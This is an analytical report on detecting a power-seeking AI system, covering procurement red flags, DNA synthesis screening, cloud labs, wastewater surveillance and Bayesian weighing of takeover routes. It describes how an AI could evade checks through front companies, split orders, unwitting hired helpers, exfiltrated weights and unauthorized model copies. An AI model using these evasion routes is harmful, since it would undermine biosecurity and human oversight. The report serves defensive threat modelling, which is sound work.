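In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo began using front companies to buy large quantities of chemicals for making the nerve agent sarin. Chemical suppliers were the first outsiders to see this warning sign, and they filled the orders. The cult also ran clinics and shops, which gave many of its purchases a plausible reason. Sales within Japan did not require export licences. Members also made purchases in the United States, and a Senate inquiry found in October 1995 that intelligence agencies there had not been following the cult.

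On 27 June 1994, about a year after the purchases began, cult members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. Police first suspected Yoshiyuki Kono, an innocent resident who had called for help, partly because he kept chemicals at home. Investigators later traced sales of sarin ingredients to the cult's front companies, and by the end of the year they also had chemical evidence from soil near its compound.

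Police were wary of acting against a registered religious organization, and making sarin was not yet a crime in itself. They finally planned a large raid for 22 March 1995. The cult expected a raid, and on 20 March it released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The purchases had given about 20 months of lead time before this second attack, but police understood what the purchases meant only in the last few months.

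### The A.Q. Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s and had access to designs for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. Dutch officials suspected him by late 1975, shortly before he left for Pakistan with the designs. Pakistan then bought parts from companies across Europe. In 1978 Frank Allaun, a British member of parliament, asked about electrical equipment that an English factory was selling to Pakistan, supposedly for a textile mill. Britain tightened its export controls, but a first shipment had already left.

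Khan later supplied Iran, North Korea and Libya. Iran began buying from him in 1987, and the outside world learned of its main enrichment plant only in 2002. Libya began buying in about 1997. According to Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence, analysts had pieced together enough by April 2000 to suspect that Libya was a customer. In October 2003 officials diverted the ship *BBC China* to Italy and found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. A Malaysian engineering firm had made the parts and said it thought they were for the oil and gas industry. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on television in February 2004.

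The warning about Libya came in time, since the country never had a working enrichment plant, but it came about six years after Libya's first purchases and 28 years after the first suspicions about Khan. Part of the delay was deliberate. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to leave Khan free so the agency could follow him. Watching a buyer can reveal the rest of a network, but it also lets the network keep trading.

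### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In early 2001 American intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes, and that summer Jordan seized a shipment of them. The CIA judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. Specialists at the US Department of Energy, who knew centrifuges better, thought the tubes better suited artillery rockets and noted that Iraq had built rockets from similar tubes before. In October 2002 US intelligence agencies adopted the CIA's view in an official estimate, although the Energy and State departments dissented.

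The US government then presented the tubes to the public as evidence of a nuclear weapons programme. On 7 March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council that it had found no sign that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges. The invasion began on 20 March, about two years after the alarm. In 2004 the American team that searched Iraq for weapons concluded that the tubes were meant for rockets.

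The agencies had detected a real purchase but misjudged its purpose. The CIA stressed that Iraq was buying the tubes in secret, at a high price and to precise measurements. But UN sanctions banned the tubes for either use, so Iraq would have hidden the purchase in any case, and the secrecy had a likelihood ratio close to 1. The earlier rockets were far better evidence of what the tubes were for. Weak evidence was enough to justify seizing the tubes, since this had little downside and the sale was illegal regardless of their purpose, but a public case for war needed much stronger evidence.

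### An AI system as the buyer

An AI system that wanted controlled goods would probably need front companies too, because sellers of such goods expect a registered business with an address. Running several convincing companies used to take a lot of human work. An AI system could handle the correspondence for many at once and answer technical questions better than most go-betweens, so a customer's ignorance of the product would become a less useful red flag. It could also split its purchases into many small orders and hire people to receive them. These people, like the workers on RentAHuman, need not know who is employing them. Even a skilled manufacturer can misunderstand what its parts are for, judging by the Malaysian firm's account.

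Physical checks would keep more of their value because the goods still have to arrive somewhere, and an inspector who visits can see whether the laboratory exists. Each new helper might also become suspicious and talk to the police. The seller doesn't need to work out whether a person or an AI system is behind the order, because it should refuse a dangerous sale to either.

### The steps of DNA screening

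Almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA or RNA, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio for the US think tank IFP. A DNA order reveals more than an order for laboratory equipment because the seller can see who the customer is and exactly which sequence they want.

Synthesis screening means checking gene-synthesis orders, and the customers who place them, for signs of danger. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Companies developed the first screening software in the mid-2000s.

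The customer check establishes who is ordering, whether they belong to a real institution, and whether they appear on a sanctions list. It is the expensive part of screening. IFP cites a study in which human review cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate.

Software checks the ordered sequence against databases of known pathogens and toxins, and a person reviews the order if there is a match. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack writes that his company and others like it then look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company can refuse the order and report it. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from the US health department, also recommends recording every transfer of a sequence of concern.

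Screening has an advantage over intrusion detection because the seller controls the timing. OpenAI's agents kept moving through Hugging Face's systems while the alerts were awaiting human review, but a DNA company can hold a suspicious order until somebody has reviewed it. Timely warning therefore depends less on how fast the company works than on whether it screens orders at all. Gammack calls the current arrangement largely an honour system. The Sentinel Bio staff had a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome delivered to a shared office without being asked any questions.

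### Sequences that AI has redesigned

Protein-design software can change much of a protein's sequence while keeping its shape, and possibly its function, similar. Screening software that looks for resemblance to known threats may therefore miss a redesigned version of a dangerous protein. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested whether screening tools would still recognize such proteins.

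Researchers used freely available AI software to design more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and submitted them to four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study*. They worked on computers and made none of the proteins. Thousands of variants passed undetected. The researchers then worked with the tools' makers on a software fix and repeated the test. GlobalSpec reports that the updated tools caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences.

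The two results are not directly comparable because the count from before the fix covers all the variants, while the 97 percent covers only those the researchers predicted to be most dangerous. Those predictions also come from computer models. IFP notes that a few harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way did not reliably keep their function when researchers made them, so some of the missed sequences might not have worked.

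The study is good evidence that developers can repair a flaw of this kind once they know about it. In *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz summarizes the result as showing that updated software can flag altered proteins of concern. The study is weaker evidence about future designs, because the design tools date from about 2023 and the fix is for variants of known threats. One scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre considers predicting entirely new dangerous proteins a significant challenge still to come. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that AI agents' growing abilities may make many current screening methods inadequate without further fixes. Alexanian also co-authored the *Science* study.

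US policy was supposed to respond to this problem in October 2026 by having companies judge whether a sequence is dangerous by what it does rather than by what it resembles. Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, 11 days before the deadline, that the promised guidance had not appeared. The White House replaced the whole framework in November.

### Where the law requires screening

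In late 2026, no country appears to require every seller to screen every order.

| Place | Legal position |
|---|---|
| United States | Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy from certified sellers that screen; the rule takes full effect in October 2027 |
| California | A law of September 2026 requires sellers and machine makers to follow a screening framework |
| European Union | The proposed Biotech Act would require screening |
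| United Kingdom | The government named mandatory screening a priority in 2025 |
| New Zealand | The government has introduced legislation |
| China | Some leading companies screen voluntarily |

*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, explains the US DNA screening policy of 5 November. To be certified, sellers must check their customers, use screening software verified by the standards institute NIST, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also send test orders to see whether the screening works. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories or individuals, so a front company that took no federal money could buy from an uncertified seller without breaking the rules.

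NIST's part depends on funding it may not receive. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to privately funded buyers. Under the Senate version, the Commerce Department would require gene-synthesis companies to screen both orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists the House version as still in committee.

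California acted first, and CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026) reports that its gene-synthesis bill became law on 30 September. The bill bases its framework on federal standards, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026). An earlier version, analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026), named the 2024 federal framework, which the White House has since replaced. Companies may therefore need guidance on which standard applies. Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap* reports that full negotiations on Europe's Biotech Act had not begun by mid-2026.

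American rules can still influence companies elsewhere. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) argues that foreign sellers may adopt screening to keep access to the US market. IFP describes a German company that bought a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. This incentive is weaker for a company that sells only to buyers who don't care whether it screens.

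### How many sellers screen

Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of sellers that screen orders. IFP counts roughly 200 companies worldwide that sell gene-length DNA, a third of them in China and a quarter in the United States. An older, often-repeated estimate is that members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, who have agreed to screen, have about 80 percent of the world's production capacity. Because the estimate measures capacity, it is a poor guide to how many companies screen, which matters because a dangerous buyer needs only one company that doesn't.

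The 2024 US framework required gene-synthesis companies only to declare that they screened orders. Independent researchers later placed test orders and found that some of those companies did not screen well enough. The results are mostly unpublished, because naming the companies would show attackers where to order. *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, a project of the US research consortium EBRC, aims to measure screening practice across the industry, which could provide a baseline without exposing individual companies.

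IFP's proposal calls for more than 80 percent of sellers to screen by 2030, with 90 percent of sellers correctly identifying dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 percent of sellers screened and each caught 90 percent of dangerous orders, screening would stop 72 percent (0.8 × 0.9) of first attempts by attackers who chose a seller at random. The proposal's authors expect deterrence and reports to the police to reduce the remaining risk. In their model, screening brings little benefit until more than half of sellers do it. The model depends on guesses about how attackers behave, since there are no known attempts to learn from, and the authors work for an organization that funds screening. Even so, many others share their conclusion that voluntary screening is too patchy. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), signed by life scientists, technologists and former White House officials, calls for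 mandatory screening and recordkeeping.

### Comparing orders across companies

Orders that look harmless to each seller separately could look suspicious to someone who saw them all. No working system compares orders across the industry. IFP reports early efforts to build a clearing house, and suggests that a shared credential for researchers could also reveal suspicious activity across companies. Such systems are difficult to build because DNA orders can reveal unpublished research that customers want to keep from competitors.

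The new US policy will help with part of the problem. NTI says verified screening services will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, which could then connect one customer's rejected orders at different companies. Orders that no service flags would stay in each seller's own records. Investigators could search those records later if something else made them suspicious, as Japanese police did with Aum's chemical purchases, but this would only help them trace a threat they had already found.

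Sentinel Bio has started a programme on other suppliers, such as contract laboratories and sellers of live pathogens, and is looking for ways to pass signs of misuse to the police. A RAND plan from August 2026 has similar aims. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) lists the plan's main elements as managing access to dangerous information, restricting materials, detecting signs of misuse and deterring attackers. Combining records from different kinds of suppliers would be especially useful for detecting a buyer that spreads its purchases among them, but it would also collect a lot of information about innocent customers.

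### Alerts from ordinary research

Most alerts come from legitimate research, and in many of them the screening tool has correctly identified a dangerous sequence. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, built a synthetic version of the Ebola virus to test treatments. Only the customer check can show that an order for such work has a harmless purpose.

There is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so the base rate is extremely low. If a tool flagged one order in 1,000, a million orders would produce 1,000 reviews, and probably none would involve an attacker. At $1,000 each, the reviews would cost $1 million, far less than a pandemic would. IFP cites an estimate that mandatory screening in the United Kingdom would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, though any such figure depends on how likely the analysts think an attack is.

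The greater danger is that reviewers who see only harmless orders stop taking alerts seriously. Surprise test orders give them real matches to find and measure how many they miss.

### Machines that print DNA in the laboratory

Benchtop synthesizers let a laboratory make its own DNA, so no outside company sees each order. The sale of the machine may be the only purchase a supplier can question, and it identifies the buyer but not what the buyer will make. IFP says few of the machines are in use so far, but expects them to spread and to produce longer sequences.

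Under the new US policy, certified suppliers will have to sell DNA-synthesis machines that run a job only if a verified screening service has authorized it, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objects that this leaves out the many machines that laboratories already own (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back old machines but does not require it. As far as Monrad and colleagues can tell, nobody works full-time on securing these machines.

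## Laboratory work, weapons production and first infections

After a weapons maker obtains its materials, the laboratory work usually happens indoors, where sellers and customs officers can't see it. Colleagues, inspectors, neighbours and companies that do experiments for hire may still notice something, but if they don't, the next sign could be a patient who falls ill.

### Signs inside a laboratory

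Most signs of weapons work in a laboratory have ordinary explanations, and few appear in any record that an outsider can search.

| Sign | Ordinary explanation | Who has a record |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments that don't fit the stated project | A side project, or poor notes | The laboratory itself |
| Staff or equipment that don't match the stated business | A new line of work; second-hand equipment | Employer and sellers; inspectors, if the laboratory needs a licence |
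| An accident or an unexplained illness among staff | Accidents happen in lawful laboratories too | The laboratory and hospitals; sometimes a regulator |
| A request to an outside laboratory | Normal outsourcing | The laboratory that receives the request |

An accident shows that a laboratory handles something dangerous, but it does not show the purpose of the work. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* notes that the risk of an accidental release exists whether or not research is peaceful, and that it grows as the number of high-containment laboratories increases. Staff and equipment are also poor clues if the weapons work takes place inside a legitimate laboratory. CDC's *DLS Secure Labs* warns that laboratories face a growing risk of infiltration by people with malicious intent.

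American laboratories that hold certain listed pathogens must register with the government and report any theft, loss or release. These rules don't reveal laboratories that never register. In December 2022 a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, found an unlicensed laboratory that no monitoring system had detected, after noticing a garden hose running through the wall of a supposedly vacant warehouse. The laboratory contained freezers full of biological samples and about a thousand mice. Federal prosecutors later charged its operator over misbranded medical tests, not weapons.

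International records are even less complete. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. Its members are supposed to declare relevant laboratories every year, but many do not.

### The Soviet programme and the Sverdlovsk release

The Soviet Union joined the convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. It ran part of the programme through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and also did genuine medical work. Tens of thousands of people took part. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

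Ten years earlier, an accident had given outsiders a glimpse of this work. In April and May 1979, an anthrax epidemic killed 68 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but American agencies suspected that a military laboratory in the city had accidentally released spores.

Either bad meat or airborne spores could have caused the deaths, so where the victims had been was much more informative than the deaths alone. Bad meat would have sickened people wherever it was sold, while spores would have sickened people downwind of the laboratory. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the laboratory to the edge of the city. Livestock had died farther south along the same line, which matched the wind direction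 shortly before the outbreak.

This evidence existed in 1979, but foreign investigators could not get it. According to the newspaper Dawn, the military did not notify civilian authorities and told hospital officials only to prepare for some kind of infectious disease. Local pathologists saved autopsy samples, which later helped disprove the meat story, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the truth in 1992, but the Russian military still hid what remained of the programme from its civilian leaders.

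The Soviet state could hide so much of its weapons programme because it controlled the police, the hospitals and the press. An AI system working through a front company would have none of these powers, at least at first, but it might need far fewer people. Much of what outsiders learned about the Soviet programme came from defectors, and a laboratory where robots do most of the work has few employees who could defect.

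### Contract and automated laboratories

A weapons maker can also hire a laboratory instead of running one. Contract research organizations use their own staff to do experiments for clients. Cloud laboratories mainly use robots, which customers direct over the internet. A customer describes the experiment in software, sends samples or uses the provider's stock, and downloads the results. This would suit an AI system, which can write code but can't physically do the lab work.

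Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025) report in *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* that customers generally have to give the provider personal details, a company or university affiliation, and payment information. Brockmann and colleagues think that limited screening might not deter a determined customer who can hide their identity and purpose. Such a customer could conceal small amounts of a dangerous product among many harmless ones, but would be highly unlikely to make military quantities undetected. Misuse would therefore probably be confined to development and testing, when a request looks most like ordinary research.

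Cloud laboratories are still difficult to access. A RAND overview listed in *Terrorism Risk Management* covers 15 of them worldwide. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most of these serve only their owners and that outsiders can use just a handful. Contracts with one provider reportedly start above $250,000 a year, and its staff ask new customers about the goals of their work and help them set it up. The post treats contract research organizations as a greater concern, because dangerous work often involves small, unusual jobs that suit human technicians better than robots.

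These conversations are a useful check, but they happen mainly because the technology is awkward to use. NSCEB's *Cloud LAB Act* (2026), a proposal from a US commission on biotechnology, would give researchers wider access to such laboratories. If opening an account became as easy as renting a server, providers would have less reason to talk to customers unless a law or industry standard required it. The forum post recommends checking customers and screening the experiments they request as well as any DNA. Automated laboratories log every instruction, which gives investigators a more complete record than a technician's notebook usually does.

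### A trial of novices with AI

AI might also help untrained people do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no instruction in laboratory techniques, and could attempt five tasks as often as they liked. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The others had only the internet.

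Three of the tasks formed a core sequence that models dual-use work. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without AI (6.6 percent) completed the sequence. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The low success rates in both groups are good evidence that practical skill was a bottleneck for novices. Participants had eight weeks and all the materials they needed, but about 94 percent failed. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because people learn manual skills better by watching than by reading.

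The trial is much weaker evidence that AI doesn't help. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. There were also hints of a benefit. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards that pooled all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

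The AI group succeeded about six days sooner in the core task that novices found easiest. Even if AI doesn't change who eventually succeeds, a person who spends less time failing in a laboratory gives others less time to notice them.

The models in the trial were more than a year old by late 2026, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with newer ones. The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. Pandora Report's *Biodefense Goes Local, H5N1 Hits Mink Farms, and AI Reshapes Bioweapons Risk* (2026) reports that the scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has called for threat assessments that consider the whole process of developing a weapon. On that view, the trial may make developing a weapon look easier than it is.

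The trial's main limitation as evidence about misaligned AI systems is that its participants were novices. A system with money could hire experienced technicians and give them a false reason for the work. The trial is therefore better evidence about a lone attacker using a chatbot than about such a system.

### Biology conversations that AI companies flag

People who ask a chatbot for help with a weapon leave a record before they buy anything, so the company that runs the chatbot may have the earliest warning sign. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that automated tools search for signs of harmful activity, flagged accounts or conversations get further assessment, and violators can lose access. NTI's *Risky Business* adds that OpenAI monitors biology conversations specifically and may contact law enforcement in extreme cases.

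In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons since the previous summer. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarizes the findings. Some users received step-by-step answers that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but reported none of the cases to the authorities, and no law required it to. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026) also records that OpenAI didn't report the cases, but it is an AI-written summary and adds little independent support.

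Most of these users were probably curious, writing fiction or testing the chatbot's limits. Reporting them all would give police too many false alarms and expose innocent people to investigation. But suspension alone wastes much of the warning's value, because a banned user can move to another company or download a model that nobody monitors. A sensible middle course would be to report people who say they want to cause harm and also take practical steps, such as trying to get materials. Hundreds of cases a year are few enough for trained staff to read.

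A misaligned system would not need to ask a chatbot for advice, so its developer would have to look for warning signs in the logs of its agents, such as the use of biological design software that no assigned task required. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that AI agents can already carry out initial interactions with such software. Biology companies and universities use this software every day, so the developer would also need to know what each agent had been assigned to do.

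### How early detection gains time

Disease surveillance is the last means of detection on this route. It can limit the spread of a contagious disease, but it can't prevent a release. Doctors usually provide the first reports, which are slow because patients have to fall ill, seek care and get the right test, and early cases of a new disease may look like flu.

Wastewater testing can detect infections even if nobody has seen a doctor. Infected people shed viral genetic material into sewers, and a laboratory can test one sample for a whole city. Standard tests detect only pathogens on a list, but metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can also detect a pathogen nobody was looking for.

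While an outbreak grows steadily, the time gained by detecting it at a smaller size is:

time gained = doubling time × log₂(size ratio)

If infections double every four days, detecting the outbreak at one-tenth the size gains about 13 days (4 × log₂(10)). The gain is the same whether detection comes at 100 infections instead of 1,000, or at 1,000 instead of 10,000.

Slow processing can cancel the benefit of a more sensitive test. The same outbreak would grow about elevenfold in the 14 days it might take to collect, sequence and analyse a sample, so a test that was ten times as sensitive but took two weeks longer would give no earlier warning.

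The calculation does not apply to a disease that doesn't spread between people. Anthrax rarely spreads this way, so in a case like Sverdlovsk, hospital patients would still be the first sign.

### How sensitive wastewater sequencing is

Viruses are hard to find in sewage because nearly everything else in it has genetic material too. *Sequencing the wastewater virome* cites a study in which fewer than 0.6 percent of the genetic fragments came from viruses, even after the researchers tried to concentrate the viruses. Most viruses in sewage infect bacteria or plants. Finding a rare human virus therefore means reading an enormous number of fragments, which costs money.

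In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated that cost from three earlier American studies. They compared how much of each virus the studies had found with how many people were infected at the time. The table gives the yearly cost of monitoring one site well enough to detect a virus before it has infected a given share of the population.

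| Virus and method | Detected by 1% infected | Detected by 0.01% infected |
|---|---|---|
| Norovirus, reading everything | $52,200 to $141,000 | $141,000 to $5.91 million |
| Covid-19 virus, reading everything | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $1.98 million to over $1 billion |
| Covid-19 virus, with a panel that enriches known viruses | $69,100 to $101,000 | $69,100 to $287,000 |

In a city of one million, the two columns correspond to 10,000 and 100 infections. With a four-day doubling time, the outbreak would reach 100 infections about 27 days before it reached 10,000. The panel makes this affordable, but it may reduce sensitivity to viruses it wasn't designed for, possibly including an engineered one.

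The ranges are wide because sewers and laboratory methods differ. Grimm and colleagues developed the estimates at what is now SecureBio Detection, a non-profit that runs a sequencing programme and so has a stake in the method. Even so, their figures give little reason to expect a cheap detector of unknown respiratory viruses.

### Programmes now running

SecureBio Detection and its university partners run CASPER, a network that sequences American wastewater. CIDRAP's *Detection of a single measles infection using untargeted ultra-deep metagenomic sequencing* reports that in September 2025 the network detected what appears to have been a single measles infection among more than a million people. Only 43 of the more than 900 million fragments sequenced matched the virus.

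The detection was impressive but late. The network collected the sample on 14 September and found the virus on 3 October, after the county health department had confirmed the child's infection. One success also isn't enough to estimate a detection rate. SecureBio Detection (2026) had counted 21 measles detections by March but acknowledged that calculating a rate would also require knowing how many cases the network had missed.

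CASPER has since become faster, and by March 2026 its best time from collecting a sample to notifying a local health partner was seven days. SecureBio Detection's *Building a three day early warning* announced a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation to cut the time from 14 days to three.

| Time from sample to result or notice | Growth of an outbreak that doubles every four days |
|---|---|
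| 19 days (the 2025 measles sample) | 27-fold |
| 14 days (starting point for the grant) | 11-fold |
| 7 days (best case by March 2026) | 3.4-fold |
| 3 days (target) | 1.7-fold |

Reaching the target would gain 11 days, as much as making the test almost seven times as sensitive.

The network also looks for signs of genetic engineering. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* describes one such find, a harmless engineered virus that came from vaccine development near a sampling site. An engineered sequence therefore justifies an investigation but doesn't prove an attack. AI models now do the initial review of suspicious fragments, which has cut the human workload by about 80 percent, but the staff would need an independent check if they suspected an AI system of causing an outbreak.

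Some respiratory viruses are hard to detect in sewage, so SecureBio Detection also sequences nasal swabs from volunteers in Boston and had collected more than 16,000 by March. Aircraft wastewater is another option. In a preliminary comparison, a much larger share of the genetic material came from human viruses in aircraft wastewater than in municipal sewage.

Government programmes are less certain. The CDC's 2027 budget request supports Biothreat Radar, a programme that would include metagenomic sequencing at ports of entry. NOTUS's *RFK Jr. Touted a CDC Biosurveillance Program That Doesn’t Appear to Exist* quotes sources inside and outside the agency who said the programme did not seem to exist yet. The Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* (2026) reported in May that the existing national wastewater surveillance system would run out of money unless Congress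 acted.

The Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026) describes Britain's mSCAPE sequencing programme as promising, but argues that health officials also need help deciding what to do with the results. If an outbreak doubles every four days, it will be twice as large after an official waits four days for more evidence.

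### Drones, robots and other conventional arms

An AI system would need factories to make drones or armed robots, and factories are much easier to spot than laboratories. Satellite images show new buildings, trade records show imports of motors and batteries, and many governments publish their larger military contracts.

But lawful rearmament produces the same signs, and there is a lot of it. NATO members agreed in June 2025 to raise defence and related spending to 5 percent of their economic output by 2035. Ukraine built more than a million drones in 2024, many of them in small workshops. As a sign of an AI threat, another drone factory therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A misaligned system might not need its own factory, since it could run a company that wins ordinary contracts, or take control of weapons that an army has already bought.

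Investigators would learn more by asking who receives the weapons and who can command them. A factory that produces more than its customers order would need explaining, as would software that lets a manufacturer control weapons after delivery. An auditor could match output against deliveries, much as compute accounting matches chips against authorized work. Manufacturers and armed forces hold those figures and usually keep them secret for reasons unrelated to AI.

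## Telling the routes apart when signs overlap

A stolen password, an odd laboratory order and a burst of similar posts would normally go to three different specialists, who would each tend to explain the sign by the threat they know best. But an AI system could mix methods, such as by hacking a bank to pay for laboratory work, and ordinary people produce nearly all the same signs. Analysts therefore have to compare the explanations, and their conclusion affects what they do next. If they suspect a weapons project, they should look for the laboratory. If they suspect a cyber-led takeover, they should first cut off access and save the logs.

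### Thirteen signs and four explanations

The table compares the three routes with ordinary causes, meaning anything other than a misaligned AI system seeking power, such as mistakes, politics, research, crime or human terrorists. In the table, ++ means a warning sign strongly favours an explanation, + means it weakly favours it, 0 means it makes little difference, and − means it counts against it. These are rough judgements, because nobody has measured how often each sign appears under each explanation.

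| Sign | Ordinary | Persuasion | Cyber | Weapons | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money from an unclear source | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Every route costs money, and fraud is common |
| False identities | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Scammers and spies use them, and any route might |
| Newly created accounts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Almost any new activity online needs one |
| Helpers who don't know the purpose of their work | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Casual workers often don't, and software needs hands on every route |
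| Many accounts arguing for one conclusion | + | + | − | − | Political campaigns do this, while intruders and weapons makers avoid attention |
| A model that pushes test users towards one view | 0 | ++ | 0 | 0 | Training can cause it by accident, but only persuasion depends on it |
| A campaign to keep one model in service | + | + | 0 | 0 | Fond users campaign without any encouragement |
| Logins with stolen passwords | + | 0 | + | 0 | Thieves do this every day |
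| Copies of a language model running without permission | 0 | + | ++ | 0 | Thieves steal access to models too, but a cyber-led system needs somewhere to run |
| Model weights copied out without approval | + | 0 | ++ | 0 | Spies want them, and a system that has them can outlive its developer's control |
| An order for dangerous DNA that doesn't fit the customer | 0 | − | − | ++ | Researchers place most such orders, but the other two routes have no use for them |
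| Laboratory equipment sent to a firm with no laboratory | 0 | − | − | ++ | A reseller is the main innocent explanation |
| An engineered pathogen in patients with no link to a laboratory | 0 | − | − | ++ | A laboratory accident is the main alternative |

A double plus is mainly useful for telling one route from another. For example, a system trying to win votes has no reason to buy pathogen DNA, so a suspicious DNA order makes persuasion less likely, even if nobody can tell whether a person or an AI system placed it. A double plus does not make an explanation probable, because ordinary causes are so much more common.

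### Money, false names and helpers

The first four signs do little to tell the routes apart, although people tend to find them the most sinister. On every route, a system would need money, whether to advertise, rent servers or buy chemicals. It would also need false identities, whether to post as a citizen, open a cloud account or run a front company, and people to do physical work.

Ordinary criminals also need all of these things. In an MIT timeline of reported AI incidents, the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* describes a hacktivist with stolen access keys, several people seeking money and a state spy, all of whom used AI to attack multiple victims. States may also combine methods. BISI's *AI in State-Directed Influence* describes Chinese-linked operators using AI for hacking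 and, in other operations, for political posts across several platforms. An analyst who saw both kinds of activity together could not conclude that a single AI system was behind them.

An example with invented figures shows how little an analyst can learn from these signs. Suppose that false identities appear in 60 percent of suspicious cases with ordinary causes and in 90 percent of cases on each of the three routes. If the initial probability is 97 percent for ordinary causes and 1 percent for each route, finding a false identity raises each route to about 1.5 percent. If the other three signs had the same rates and all four were independent, seeing them all would raise each route to 4.5 percent. The three routes would still be equally likely, so the analyst would be a little more worried but wouldn't know which route to look for.

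Even 4.5 percent is too high, because the four signs tend to occur together. A false identity usually needs a new account, and a hired helper needs to be paid. Investigators would learn more from what the money bought, since paying for server time and paying for a fermenter suggest different routes.

### A worked example with four explanations

The following calculation is illustrative, and its probabilities are made up. It uses Bayes' rule for several explanations at once. The analyst multiplies the starting probability of each explanation by the probability of the sign under that explanation, then divides each product by the total:

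P(explanation after sign) = P(explanation) × P(sign, if explanation is true) ÷ sum of these products for all explanations

The sign could be an alert that copies of a language model are running on a company's servers without permission.

| Explanation | Before | Probability of the sign | Product | After one sign | After a second, independent sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary causes | 97% | 2% | 0.0194 | 80.8% | 19.3% |
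| Persuasion-led | 1% | 4% | 0.0004 | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Cyber-led | 1% | 40% | 0.0040 | 16.7% | 79.7% |
| Weapons-led | 1% | 2% | 0.0002 | 0.8% | 0.2% |

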